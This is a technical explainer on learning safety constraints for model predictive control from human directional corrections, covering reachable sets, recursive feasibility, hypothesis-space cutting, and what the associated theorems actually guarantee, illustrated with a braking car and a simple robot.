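# Learning safety constraints for model predictive control from human feedback, and what can be guaranteed about them

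## Model predictive control and what it means for a constraint to be safe

Model predictive control (MPC) controls a machine by planning a short stretch ahead, carrying out only the first step of the plan, and then planning again from wherever the machine ends up. Chemical plants, oil refineries and many robots rely on it. Part of its appeal is that the planner accepts hard limits. For example, an engineer can ask for the quickest route across a room that stays at least half a metre from every person in it, and the planner will reject any route that comes closer, however quick.

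A limit like that is a *safety constraint*: a condition that every plan must satisfy. Usually an engineer writes it down before the machine runs, which makes it a *specified constraint*. But some kinds of safety are hard to put into a formula, so a robot can try to infer the condition from what people do, such as pushing its arm aside, pressing a stop button, demonstrating the task, or picking the better of two motions. The result is a *learned constraint*. Some methods for learning one come with mathematical proofs, but what they prove is narrower than a guarantee that nobody will get hurt. To see why, it helps to start with the controller.

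### How the controller plans

A car driving straight at a wall illustrates the terms used in model predictive control. The *state* is everything the planner needs to know about the present, here the distance $d$ to the wall and the speed $v$. The *action* is what the planner chooses, here how hard to brake, from 0 to 5 m/s². The *dynamics* determine the next state from the current state and action, and for the car they are school mechanics. A *cost* scores each plan, and in this example it increases with braking because passengers dislike it. The *horizon* is the length of the plan. The *constraint* is that the car must not go through the wall, so $d \ge 0$. Control engineers write this as $-d \le 0$, so that every constraint requires some quantity not to rise above zero. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) test a learning algorithm on such a car in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step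 Improvement Guarantees*, though the numbers here are only for illustration.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, write the general problem like this:

$$\min_{u_0,\ldots,u_{T-1}}\ \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(x_t,u_t)+h(x_T)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t),\quad g_\theta(x_{0:T},u_{0:T-1})\le 0$$

Here $x_t$ is the robot's state $t$ steps from now, so $x_0$ is its current state, and $u_t$ is the action at step $t$. The horizon $T$ is the number of steps in the plan. The function $f$ is the dynamics, $c$ is the running cost of each step, and $h$ is a final cost that depends on where the plan ends. The safety constraint $g_\theta$ depends on the whole planned trajectory, which consists of the states $x_{0:T}$ and the actions $u_{0:T-1}$. The subscript $\theta$ is the *constraint parameter*, the list of numbers that the robot has to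 learn.

Xie and colleagues mostly build the constraint as a weighted sum of *features*, each of them a fixed function of the planned trajectory:

$$g_\theta = \phi_0+\theta_1\phi_1+\cdots+\theta_r\phi_r$$

The weight on $\phi_0$ is fixed at one because otherwise multiplying all the weights by ten would change the parameter but not the constraint. For the car, three features of the last planned state are enough: $-d_T$, the constant 1, and $v_T^2$. They give the constraint $-d_T+\theta_1+\theta_2 v_T^2\le 0$. With both parameters at zero, the plan only has to end on the near side of the wall. Since the car never reverses, such a plan never crosses the wall. With $\theta_2$ still at zero, setting $\theta_1$ to 2 requires a gap of at least two metres. A positive $\theta_2$ requires a larger gap the faster the car is moving at the end of the plan.

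Stanford ASL's *Lecture 11* (2026) describes a loop that measures the state, solves the planning problem, applies the first action, waits for the next time step and starts again. If the problem has no solution, the loop reports "problem infeasible" and stops. However long the horizon, standard MPC applies only the first action of each plan. It discards the others because they were based on a prediction, and a new measurement is more useful than an old prediction. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a four-rotor drone whose trajectory planner runs about ten times a second, while a simpler flight controller beneath it tracks the plan at around 200 times a second.

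### Eight metres from the wall

A car at speed $v$ that brakes at 5 m/s² needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop, which is 10 m at 10 m/s. If the car is 8 m from the wall at that speed, it will crash, even though the constraint $-d\le 0$ on its distance $d$ from the wall still holds with 8 m to spare. The driver or planner can only reduce the speed of the impact, to about 4.5 m/s at best.

Control theorists therefore distinguish two sets of states. The *failure set* contains the states in which the harm has already happened, which for the car means $d<0$. The *backward reachable tube* contains the failure set and every state from which failure can no longer be avoided, which for the car means $d<v^2/10$. This threshold distance grows with the square of the speed, from 2.5 m at 5 m/s to 10 m at 10 m/s and 40 m at 20 m/s.

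The failure set depends only on where the wall is, but the tube also depends on the car. If worn brakes limit the same car to 2.5 m/s², the tube at 10 m/s extends 20 m from the wall. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, computed tubes around a round obstacle for two simulated vehicles that differed only in how sharply they could turn and change speed, and the less agile vehicle had the larger tube. The tube also depends on possible disturbances. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses the common worst-case definition, under which a state belongs to the tube if some disturbance would force the system into failure however it is controlled. If a patch of wet road could cut the braking to 4 m/s², the stopping distance from 10 m/s is 12.5 m, so a car 11 m from the wall is inside the tube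 even though it would stop a metre short of the wall on a dry road.

There is a standard recipe for computing a tube. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, give it in this form:

$$V(s)=\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a} V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}$$

The function $\ell$ measures how far state $s$ is from failure and is negative inside the failure set; for the car it is simply $d$. The value $V(s)$ is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it acts as well as possible from $s$ onwards, and the tube is the set of states where $V$ is negative. For the car, $V=d-v^2/10$. At 12 m and 10 m/s, $V$ is 2, so the car can stop two metres short. At 8 m and the same speed, $V$ is −2, so the car is in the tube. This method is exact but takes a lot of computation. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review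 of these methods, puts the practical limit for computing $V$ on a grid at about six continuous state variables. The car has two, but an arm with six joints has twelve, a position and a speed for each joint. For most robots of practical interest, engineers therefore use approximations of the tube.

A *control-invariant set* is a set of states in which some allowed action always keeps the system inside the set. The parked states, with $v=0$ and the car on the near side of the wall, form one because the car stays parked if it does nothing. Hsu and colleagues remark that a robot confined to a set like this is perfectly safe but may not satisfy some customers. They also recall prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp because they could not secure a safe merge onto a moderately busy highway. The useful control-invariant sets are the large ones, and the largest is everything outside the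 tube, provided the tube is computed over an infinite time horizon. For the car, this is the set of states with $d\ge v^2/10$.

The plain constraint $d\ge 0$ does not define a control-invariant set, since it includes the car at 8 m. Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Terminal Constraints* that shrinking a control-invariant set for extra caution can make it lose this property. Suppose the set allows only distances of 12 m or more and speeds up to 10 m/s. The car can stop in time from every state in this set, but a car at exactly 12 m and 10 m/s will be closer than 12 m a moment later whatever it does, and so will leave the set. This matters for learned sets in particular, because erring on the side of caution when learning a set does not by itself show that the set is safe.

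Papers define "safe set" differently. Hao and colleagues use the term for the states that currently satisfy the constraint. Hsu and colleagues reserve it for a control-invariant set that avoids failure, and they warn against confusing this with the set of states that merely satisfy the constraint. The car at 8 m is therefore in the safe set under the first definition but not the second.

### A planner that runs out of plans

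The planner can also contribute to the trouble. In this example, it has a horizon of one second and replans every tenth of a second, and both parameters in the car's constraint are zero. The car starts 15 m from the wall at 10 m/s. Coasting for a second would bring it to 5 m, which satisfies the constraint and incurs no penalty, so it coasts. It does the same at 14 m, 13 m, 12 m and 11 m. At 10 m, the last point from which full braking would still work, coasting for a second would end exactly at the wall without crossing it. Coasting is therefore still allowed, and the car coasts again. A tenth of a second later, it is at 9 m and the crash is certain, although every plan so far has satisfied the constraint.

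The planner also does not detect the problem immediately. If the car is 8 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, one second of full braking covers 7.5 m. This plan is allowed because it ends 0.5 m from the wall, even though the car is still moving at 5 m/s. After 0.1 s of full braking, there is still an allowed plan, with a margin of 2.5 cm. After 0.2 s there is none, because the car has 6.1 m left and would travel 6.5 m in the next second even under full braking.

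This controller lacks *recursive feasibility*, the property that if it finds an allowed plan now, it will find one at every later step. Replanning alone does not guarantee this property, according to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026). The lecture notes *Recursive feasibility* include a small worked example in which the solver succeeds once, then fails at the next step and returns "not a number" instead of an action. They then raise the possibility of the same failure in a car's anti-lock brakes. The "stop" in the Stanford loop ends the computation without stopping the car.

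Setting $\theta_2=0.1$ solves the problem for this car, because every plan must then end in a state from which the car can still stop. These states form a control-invariant set, and requiring plans to end in such a set is the usual way to ensure recursive feasibility. The planner now rejects the 8 m state immediately and, more importantly, a car that starts with an allowed plan never reaches it. Finding the equivalent value for a real robot is much harder.

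Even the corrected controller's guarantee assumes no disturbances and no modelling errors, according to *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023). If the planner's model has the car braking at 5 m/s² but the road allows only 4 m/s², a car that starts braking 10 m from the wall, as planned, hits it at about 4.5 m/s. It would hit the wall at the same speed if it braked at 5 m/s² but started only 8 m away.

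### Why learn a constraint at all

The wall constraint is easy to write as $-d\le 0$. Xie and colleagues give the harder example of a robot that must deliver food in a crowded restaurant without spilling it. Whether the food spills depends on the robot's speed, how the food's weight sits on the tray, and what the robot brushes against, and nobody has a simple formula that combines these. Their experiments include a robot arm that pours water while it moves. Qadri and colleagues give the example of an off-road vehicle that should avoid terrain that would flip it over, an instruction that is clear to a human driver but nearly useless as code.

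Such cases are awkward because people recognise the failure instantly but can't describe the states that lead to it. Nakamura and colleagues had a robot arm pick up an open bag of Skittles. Anyone can tell from a photograph whether there are sweets on the table. But if the arm yanks the bottom of the bag upwards too fast, the sweets will come out even if it then slows down or tilts the bag back, and for a moment a photograph would still show none on the table. The situation is the same as the car's at 8 m, except that no one can write down the equivalent of $v^2/10$.

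The restaurant example gives another reason to learn the constraint from human feedback. Some diners are comfortable with a robot a foot or two away and others want it farther back, so any fixed distance an engineer chooses will be wrong for somebody. If the constraint is supposed to reflect what a particular diner finds acceptable, the information has to come from that diner.

Papers tend to give these two reasons together, but they call for different ways of checking a learned constraint. Spilling is a physical event, so anyone can check whether the constraint is right about it. A comfortable distance depends on the diner, so the constraint is right if the diner is content, and there is no other standard to check it against.

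### What "guaranteed safe" can mean

Saying that a controller with a learned constraint is guaranteed safe could mean that the robot obeys the constraint it holds, that the constraint matches what the person meant, or that obeying what the person meant would prevent harm. Showing that one of these claims is true gives no evidence about the other two, and the methods for showing each have little in common.

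Whether the robot obeys its constraint is a question about the controller, and it is the question on which mathematics can prove the most. Xie and colleagues replace the hard constraint with a penalty, $-\gamma\ln(-g_\theta)$, added to the cost function, where $\gamma$ is a small positive number. The penalty grows without limit as $g_\theta$ climbs towards zero, so the optimal plan stays strictly clear of the boundary. An earlier theorem of theirs shows that, under mild technical conditions, the penalised problem has a (local) solution with $g_\theta<0$, and that this solution approaches the solution of the original problem as $\gamma$ shrinks. This guarantee covers only one plan, and the car that coasted from 15 m to 9 m also obeyed its constraint in every plan. Guaranteeing that the machine obeys for as long as it runs also requires recursive feasibility and a model that matches the machine.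 When the model is itself learned from camera images, as with the Skittles, Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect solution would only assure that the robot does all it can to avoid failure "in its representation of the world."

A robot can always obey its constraint and still be unsafe by the person's standard, because the constraint may be wrong. Xie and colleagues define the *intent set* as the set of parameters $\theta$ that the person would accept as safe. It is a set because people are imprecise; someone who wants "about two metres" will accept 1.9 and 2.2. Learning succeeds if the robot's parameter is in this set. It can fail because the feedback was insufficient or misleading, or because of *misspecification*, which no amount of feedback will fix. Misspecification means that no parameter in the *hypothesis space*, the set of parameters the robot still considers possible,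 matches what the person means by safe. For example, a passenger may want plenty of room at speed but not mind getting very close to the wall when parking. If the engineer left $v_T^2$ out of the features, the robot can learn only a fixed gap $\theta_1$, and no fixed gap matches what this passenger wants.

There are proofs about whether a robot will find the person's constraint, but they have to assume something about how people give feedback, for instance that a push on the steering wheel points towards safety. Experiments with people are needed to test such assumptions.

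Safety can also mean avoiding harm, and a constraint that matches the person's intent may still allow harm. In the framework of Xie and colleagues, a parameter is in the intent set if the person considers the resulting motion safe, so the robot learns the person's judgement of safety. That judgement can be wrong, or it can be right about the hazards the person considered and miss others. Suppose the passenger has thought carefully about the wall, the robot has learned exactly what the passenger meant, and the car brakes at 5 m/s² as intended, but a cyclist is close behind and the passenger considered only the wall. No proof about $g_\theta$ will make the constraint account for the cyclist, and neither will more feedback from the same passenger unless the passenger notices the cyclist.

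*Safeguarding autonomous systems* (2022), a literature review, reports that the functional-safety standard 61508 treats safety as the systematic reduction of risk to a tolerable level, where risk is the probability of a harmful effect multiplied by its severity. The constraint $g\le 0$ includes neither factor. A car that touches the wall at walking pace violates the same constraint as one that hits it at 20 m/s, and the constraint does not specify how often either will happen.

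A guarantee based on constraints can still account for risk if whoever makes it states the conditions under which it holds. Hsu and colleagues argue that formal methods establish the conditions under which a particular system will not suffer a specified class of catastrophic failure, rather than promising absolute safety. They connect this to the self-driving industry's *operational design domain*, which is the set of roads, weather, times of day and traffic for which engineers designed the vehicle. They also think the right kind of guarantee depends on the stakes. A small probability of failure may be acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner, but they are wary of relying on probabilities for a car, because the worst events are often the rarest, and a system that fails every time in some unusual situation can still have excellent statistics. If an engineer specified the constraint, we can at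 least ask them which failures and what kind of road it was meant to cover, whereas a learned constraint is a list of numbers, and someone has to work out afterwards what it covers.

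## How a human correction becomes a limit on the constraint

The parameters of a learned constraint start out as a guess. In the method of Xie and colleagues, a person improves the guess by correcting the robot while it moves. The person gives a *directional correction*, which indicates which way the robot's action should change, for example "brake" or "left", but not how far. The robot then makes a *cut*, removing from its hypothesis space every choice of parameters that conflicts with the correction.

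Xie and colleagues leave out the size of a correction, even though it seems to carry useful information, because using it caused problems in earlier methods.

### From pushes to directions

Engineers traditionally treated a push on a robot arm as a disturbance, so the arm gave way and then returned to its planned path when the person let go. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) argues instead that people usually push a robot because it is doing something wrong. In its example, a robot carries a coffee mug so high above a table that the mug would break if it slipped, and the robot's owner pushes the arm down. If the arm treats the push as a disturbance, it rises again, and the owner has to keep pushing until the mug arrives.

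Their robot treats the push as evidence about what it should be optimising. It scores trajectories with a weighted sum of features, such as the mug's height above the table, and the push changes the weights. To work out how, the robot first estimates the whole trajectory that the person would have liked, by bending its own:

$$\xi_H=\xi_R+\mu A^{-1}U_H$$

Here $\xi_R$ is the planned trajectory, $U_H$ is the force of the push, the matrix $A$ determines how the push spreads along the rest of the trajectory, and $\mu$ sets how far the trajectory bends. The robot then compares the two trajectories and updates its weights:

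$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\big(\Phi(\xi_H)-\Phi(\xi_R)\big)$$

The function $\Phi$ adds up the features along a trajectory, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. If the bent trajectory keeps the mug lower, the weight on height changes so that the next plan keeps the mug lower too.

Ten people tried this on a real arm with seven joints. They had to make it keep a cup upright, carry the cup closer to the table, and keep it away from a laptop. They pushed with less force and for less time than with an arm that always returned to its old path. They also felt that the learning robot understood them better, though they did not find it more predictable. One participant said that, when pushed hard enough, it sometimes "would seem to fall into another mode" and then do things correctly.

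Force might matter so much because, under the two formulas, a push that is twice as hard bends the trajectory twice as far, and so changes the weights by roughly twice as much. The person therefore has to get the strength right as well as the direction, and has no obvious way of knowing how hard to push. In a fuller account, *Physical Interaction as Communication*, the same researchers (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) acknowledge that people often interact with robots noisily, and they try to reduce the robot's unintended learning from a push.

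*Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (Jin, Murphey and colleagues, 2020) uses the direction of a correction and ignores its size. The paper points out that a size-based method needs the corrected motion to be better, by the person's standard, than the original. Many corrections meet this requirement while the robot is far from what the person wants, but fewer do as it gets closer, because a push that would have helped earlier now overshoots. A directional method requires only that a small enough step in the correction's direction would be an improvement. Half of all possible corrections meet this requirement, however close the robot already is. This makes it easy to meet, but random key presses would also meet it about half the time.

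In a simulated pendulum task, Jin and colleagues gave a size-based method corrections of three fixed sizes. With the largest, 0.00125, it learned quickly until about the thirtieth correction, when its errors rose sharply. With the smallest, 0.0008, it stayed stable but learned slowly. The directional method found the right weights in all three cases.

Seventeen volunteers then tried to teach a simulated robot arm and a simulated drone to get past obstacles that had not been programmed into the planner. With the arm, the volunteers succeeded in 97.65% of rounds using directional corrections and in 80% using sized ones. A successful round took an average of 3.66 directional corrections or 11.21 sized ones. For the drone, the success rates were 94% and 82%, and the averages were 3.27 and 12.20 corrections.

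These differences are large, but the volunteers gave their corrections on a keyboard, and the size-based method estimated the size of each correction from how long they held down a key, which is an awkward way to express a force. The results are good evidence for directional corrections with a keyboard, but they don't show how much such corrections would help someone pushing the arm by hand.

All of this work was about learning an objective, and a robot can trade one part of an objective against another. A robot that has learned a penalty for carrying mugs high will still carry them high if that saves enough time. A constraint would forbid this however much time it saved. Xie and colleagues kept the directional corrections and the cuts of Jin and colleagues, but used the corrections to learn the constraint and left the cost as the engineer wrote it.

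Research on objectives has also continued. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes cuts from batches of human preferences between trajectories. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) lets the person correct the robot by moving things in the scene around it.

### What the robot assumes about the person

At any moment, the robot has a current parameter $\theta_i$, and it makes the plan $\xi_i$ that minimises the penalised cost

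$$B(\xi,\theta_i)=J(\xi)-\gamma\ln\big(-g_{\theta_i}(\xi)\big)$$

where $J$ is the total cost of the task and the second term is the logarithmic penalty from the previous section. A larger $\gamma$ keeps the plan farther inside the constraint. Xie and colleagues hold $\gamma$ fixed while the robot learns.

The penalty also helps with learning. A hard constraint has no effect on the plan until the plan reaches the limit. If the optimal plan is to move two metres, limits of 2.5 and 3 metres both produce that plan, so a person watching it cannot tell which limit is in use. With the penalty, even a distant limit changes the plan slightly, and this effect connects a correction of the plan to the position of the limit.

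The person watches the robot carry out the first action of its plan and corrects that action. The correction must be something that can be added to the action, such as a turn of the steering wheel or a press on a pedal in a car. Xie and colleagues' simulated drone has four rotor thrusts as its action, so the shift key adds thrust to all four, the control key reduces it, and an arrow key adds thrust to one rotor and reduces it on the opposite one. The researchers avoid corrections to the state, such as "be a metre further left", because some robots cannot follow them directly. For example, a drone has to tilt before it can move sideways. Since the controller applies only the first action of a plan, the robot sets the corrections to all later actions to zero, which gives the vector $\mathbf a=(a,0,\ldots,0)$.

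To learn anything from this vector, the robot has to assume something about the person who gave it. The *direction assumption* is that the correction, on average, lowers the penalised cost as calculated with the person's own constraint:

$$\langle \bar{\mathbf a},\,-\nabla B(\xi_i,\theta_H)\rangle\ \ge 0\quad\text{for every }\theta_H\in\bar\Theta_H$$

The gradient $\nabla B$ is the direction of change in the planned actions that raises $B$ fastest, so $-\nabla B$ points downhill. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when two vectors point in broadly the same direction. The vector $\bar{\mathbf a}$ is the average correction, and $\bar\Theta_H$ is a part of the intent set large enough to contain a small ball. Writing out the gradient gives

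$$\langle \bar{\mathbf a},-\nabla J(\xi_i)\rangle+\frac{\gamma}{-g_{\theta_H}(\xi_i)}\,\langle \bar{\mathbf a},-\nabla g_{\theta_H}(\xi_i)\rangle\ \ge 0$$

The first term measures how much the correction helps with the task, and the second measures how much it helps with safety. The fraction in front of the safety term increases as the margin $-g_{\theta_H}$ shrinks. This amounts to assuming that people care mostly about the task when danger is far away and mostly about safety when it is near, which seems plausible for a passenger in a car approaching a wall.

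A correction can also loosen the constraint and make the robot less cautious. If a robot stops three metres from a table that it could safely approach, a person can correct it by telling it to go on. Xie and colleagues rely on such corrections in their drone game. The initial constraint keeps the drone from advancing to the gate that it has to fly through, and it sets off only after a few corrections.

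The *safe-plan assumption* is that the plan the person corrects is still safe by that person's standard:

$$g_{\theta_H}(\xi_i)<0\quad\text{for every }\theta_H\in\bar\Theta_H$$

The method assumes that the plan being corrected is already safe. People often object when something comes too close to danger, before it has gone wrong, and Xie and colleagues point out that correcting a vehicle after it has crashed is useless. The assumption is also required mathematically, because the logarithm in $B$ is undefined once the margin reaches zero.

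The direction assumption only has to hold on average, which is meant to allow for occasional mistakes by the human. Jin and colleagues suggest collecting several corrections to the same motion and averaging them before the robot learns from them. Xie and colleagues' algorithm, however, makes a cut after every correction, so it uses a single key press in place of the average, and a wrong press can remove the right answer.

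### One correction in one dimension

Suppose a robot chooses only how far to move forward, a distance of $u$ metres. Its cost is $(u-2)^2$, which is lowest at two metres. Its constraint is $-1+\theta u\le 0$, so it may move at most $1/\theta$ metres. The hypothesis space for $\theta$ runs from 0 to 1, the robot starts in the middle with $\theta=0.5$, and $\gamma$ is 0.1.

With $\theta=0.5$ the limit is exactly two metres, but the penalty makes the robot stop sooner. The penalised cost is $(u-2)^2-0.1\ln(1-0.5u)$, and it is lowest where its slope is zero:

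$$2(u-2)+\frac{0.05}{1-0.5u}=0$$

This simplifies to $(2-u)^2=0.05$, so the robot plans to move about 1.776 m. The person sees this and says "back", which the robot records as $a=-1$. It keeps the plan fixed at 1.776 and works out which values of $\theta$ the person could have had in mind.

According to the safe-plan assumption, 1.776 m is within the person's limit. That means $-1+1.776\,\theta<0$, so $\theta$ is less than about 0.563.

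According to the direction assumption, moving back lowers the person's penalised cost. The slope of that cost at 1.776 therefore cannot be negative:

$$-0.447+\frac{0.1\,\theta}{1-1.776\,\theta}\ \ge 0$$

The denominator is positive under the safe-plan assumption, so we can multiply both sides by it to get $0.1\,\theta\ge 0.447-0.794\,\theta$, which simplifies to $\theta\ge 0.5$.

The correction leaves $\theta$ between 0.5, set by the direction assumption, and about 0.563, set by the safe-plan assumption. In metres, the person's limit is between 1.776 and 2. This range fits the correction, because the person wanted the robot to be more careful than a two-metre limit would make it but did not think 1.776 m was too far. The single "back" removed about 94% of the hypothesis space.

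Suppose the person's own value is 0.55, which corresponds to a limit of about 1.82 m. The planned 1.776 m is only 4 cm inside that limit. The person's own penalised cost is lowest at about 1.67 m, which is 15 cm inside it. So the person has a reason to say "back" even though the plan is safe, and the cut does not remove 0.55.

The robot's next guess for $\theta$ is the midpoint of the remaining interval, about 0.531, so it plans to move 1.71 m. The person says "back" again, and the direction assumption raises the lower end to 0.531. The safe-plan assumption requires only that $\theta$ be less than 0.585, which doesn't narrow the interval because the upper end is already 0.563. In this example, the safe-plan assumption lowers the upper end only when the person corrects a plan that goes farther than any they have corrected before. The next guess is 0.547, already close to 0.55.

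The example also shows what Jin and colleagues meant about the size of a correction. When the robot plans to move 1.776 m, a push back of up to about 28 cm lowers the person's own penalised cost, and a longer push raises it. When the plan is 1.70 m, "back" is still the correct direction, but the longest useful push is only about 7 cm.

### Cutting with several weights

With several weights, the robot does the same thing in more dimensions. Let a prime mark the rate at which a quantity changes as the planned actions move in the direction of the correction, so that $J'=\langle\bar{\mathbf a},\nabla J(\xi_i)\rangle$ and $g'_\theta=\langle\bar{\mathbf a},\nabla g_\theta(\xi_i)\rangle$. The direction assumption then requires

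$$J'+\frac{\gamma\,g'_\theta}{-g_\theta}\ \le 0$$

The safe-plan assumption makes $-g_\theta$ positive, so multiplying by it keeps the inequality the right way round:

$$-J'\,g_\theta+\gamma\,g'_\theta\ \le 0$$

Writing the constraint as $g_\theta=\phi_0+\theta^{\top}\phi$, where $\theta^{\top}\phi$ is short for $\theta_1\phi_1+\cdots+\theta_r\phi_r$, and collecting the terms that contain $\theta$ gives

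$$\theta^{\top}\big(\gamma\phi'-J'\phi\big)\ \le\ J'\phi_0-\gamma\phi_0'$$

The robot can calculate everything here except $\theta$ from its own plan and the correction. The inequality is linear in $\theta$, so the parameters that satisfy it form a *half-space*, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. With two weights the boundary is a straight line, and with three it is a plane. The safe-plan assumption gives another half-space:

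$$\theta^{\top}\phi<-\phi_0$$

The robot keeps only the parameters that lie in both half-spaces and that no earlier correction has removed. Since the original hypothesis space is a box, the remaining set always has flat sides, even after many cuts. The boundaries are flat because the parameters enter the constraint through a weighted sum. If they entered in a more complicated way, the boundaries could be curved.

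The formula also shows why the size of the correction doesn't affect the limit. Doubling the correction doubles every term with a prime, and so doubles both sides of the direction inequality. The safe-plan inequality doesn't contain the correction.

The boundary from the direction assumption always passes through the robot's current parameter $\theta_i$. The plan minimises the penalised cost for $\theta_i$, so the gradient $\nabla B(\xi_i,\theta_i)$ is zero at that plan, and the direction inequality holds with equality at $\theta_i$ for any correction. A person whose constraint matched the robot's exactly would have no reason to make a small change to the plan in any direction. Someone with a constraint on one side of the boundary would want a change in the direction of the correction, and someone on the other side would want the opposite. The direction of the correction can tilt the boundary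 but cannot move it off $\theta_i$. In one dimension the boundary is just the point $\theta_i$, which is why the lower end in the example was exactly 0.5.

The proof assumes that only the dynamics and the penalty limit the planner's actions. If the best plan applies a car's brakes fully, for example, the gradient may not be zero, and the boundary may not pass through the current parameter.

Since the boundary goes through $\theta_i$, the robot's choice of $\theta_i$ affects how much the next cut removes. Xie and colleagues limit the number of corrections needed by placing $\theta_i$ near the centre of the hypothesis space, where a cut is sure to remove a good share of it, because a cut near the edge might remove only a sliver. The person also has to stop correcting once $\theta_i$ is well inside $\bar\Theta_H$, because any further cut would go through the set that the robot is trying to find.

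The car from the previous section shows a cut with two weights. Its constraint is $-d_T+\theta_1+\theta_2v_T^2\le 0$, where $d_T$ is its distance from the wall at the end of the plan and $v_T$ its speed there. To keep the arithmetic short, let the car hold a single braking rate $u$ throughout a one-second plan, with a cost of $0.1u^2$ and $\gamma=1$. It is 20 m from the wall at 10 m/s, and both weights are zero. It plans to brake very gently and to end the second about 10.1 m from the wall at 9.75 m/s. The passenger says "brake". The two half-spaces are then roughly

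$$\theta_1+490\,\theta_2\ge 0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \theta_1+95\,\theta_2<10.1$$

The boundary of the direction half-space always passes through the current parameter, here $(0,0)$. The passenger evidently wants more room, but it is not yet clear what kind, because a fixed gap of two metres, $(2,0)$, and a gap that grows with speed, $(0,\,0.1)$, are both still possible. If the car had instead been 12 m from the wall at 2 m/s, the same word would have given $\theta_1+74\,\theta_2\ge 0$, whose boundary has a different slope. Corrections at different speeds therefore let the robot tell the two weights apart.

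The distance at which the passenger speaks matters even more. If the car is 15 m from the wall when the passenger says "brake", the safe-plan half-space becomes about $\theta_1+91\,\theta_2<5.2$. This removes $(0,\,0.1)$, the parameter that would always let the car stop in time. The car can still stop, since it needs only 10 m, but its plan ends about 5.2 m from the wall at 9.5 m/s, where it would need 9 m. The safe-plan assumption requires the passenger to speak while the plan is still safe, which is earlier than the last moment at which the car could stop in time. In their drone game, Xie and colleagues draw the current plan on the screen as a red curve, which makes it easier to judge whether the plan is safe. A passenger in a car would normally have to guess the plan.

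### Stopping the robot while it learns

While a robot is still learning, its constraint may be badly wrong, so Xie and colleagues let the person trigger an emergency stop and restart the robot from a safe position. In their simulated games, the person does this by pressing the enter key.

The stop also supports the safe-plan assumption. Xie and colleagues assume that the person considers everything before the stop safe, so any correction the robot has received by then counts as a correction to a safe plan. This relies heavily on the person's reaction time. If someone presses the key half a second late, the algorithm treats that half-second as safe too.

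The robot learns nothing from the stop itself, because the algorithm makes no cut and the robot restarts with the same parameter. A stop shows that something is wrong but not which way the action should have changed, and the direction half-space cannot be calculated without that. If the person only ever pressed stop, the robot would go on making the same mistake, so the person has to correct it before stopping it if it is to learn.

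Jin and colleagues found that this can work in practice. They had one novice teach a real drone to fly through a gate, and the drone stopped automatically if it detected that it was too close to the gate. On the third flight it headed for the left pillar, and the novice pressed a key to steer it away just before the automatic stop ended the flight. The correction still counted, and on the fourth flight the drone went through. They report that people usually see a collision coming and correct the robot before it stops.

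The drone's automatic stop is itself a specified constraint. The planner had no information about the gate and had to learn how to fly through it, while this simple rule from the engineers protected the drone from the planner's mistakes. When Xie and colleagues taught a real robot arm to pour water, they also sealed the nozzle of the watering pot as a precaution until the person was satisfied with the motion.

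Neither a person's stop nor an automatic one can prevent the harm once the robot is inside the backward reachable tube.

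## What the convergence and misspecification theorems prove

Xie and colleagues prove two theorems about their cutting method. The convergence theorem gives an upper bound on the number of corrections needed before the robot's parameter is in the intent set, provided every correction meets the direction and safe-plan assumptions. The misspecification theorem covers the case where the intent set lies outside the engineer's initial box of parameters. Both theorems depend on each correction removing a large share of the hypothesis space. Xie and colleagues use the wrong value for this share, but an older result about ellipsoids shows that the convergence theorem holds with a different bound and the misspecification theorem holds unchanged.

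### Finding the middle of the hypothesis space

Each correction cuts the hypothesis space through the robot's current parameter. With a single weight, the space is an interval, and a robot that always uses the midpoint removes at least half of it with each correction. With two weights, guaranteeing half may not be possible, since a triangle has no point through which every line halves its area. The robot must instead use a point where even the worst cut removes a large part of the space.

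*Localization and Cutting-Plane Methods*, Boyd's lecture slides on optimisation, compares several such points. Any cut through the centre of gravity removes at least 37% of the volume, however many dimensions there are, but the centre of gravity is easy to compute only in two or three dimensions. Boyd's recorded lecture *ConvexOptimizationII-Lecture06* explains a way of estimating it called hit-and-run. The method starts anywhere in the region, picks a random direction, jumps to a random point on the line through the region in that direction, and repeats. The average of the points visited approaches the centre of gravity. Xie and colleagues decided against this method because it can require a great many points.

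The centre of the largest ball that fits in the region is much easier to find, but its position depends on the units. In the car's constraint, $\theta_1$ is a gap in metres and $\theta_2$ multiplies the square of the speed, so a sensible box might run from 0 to 10 for $\theta_1$ and from 0 to 0.2 for $\theta_2$. The largest circle in this box has a radius of 0.1 and fits anywhere along its length. If the circle's centre is at $\theta_1=0.1$, a passenger who asks for a larger gap removes only 1% of the box.

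An ellipse can stretch to fill the box, so its centre is in the middle, at $(5,\,0.1)$. If the engineer switches from metres to millimetres, the largest ellipse stretches along with the box and its centre stays at the same physical gap. This is why Xie and colleagues set the robot's next parameter to the centre of the largest ellipsoid inside the hypothesis space. An ellipsoid consists of the points $Hz+d$, where $z$ ranges over a ball of radius one, the matrix $H$ stretches the ball, and $d$ is the centre. If side $j$ of the hypothesis space is the limit $n_j^{\top}\theta\le c_j$, the robot solves

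$$\max_{H,\,d}\ \log\det H\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|Hn_j\|+d^{\top}n_j\le c_j\ \text{ for every side } j$$

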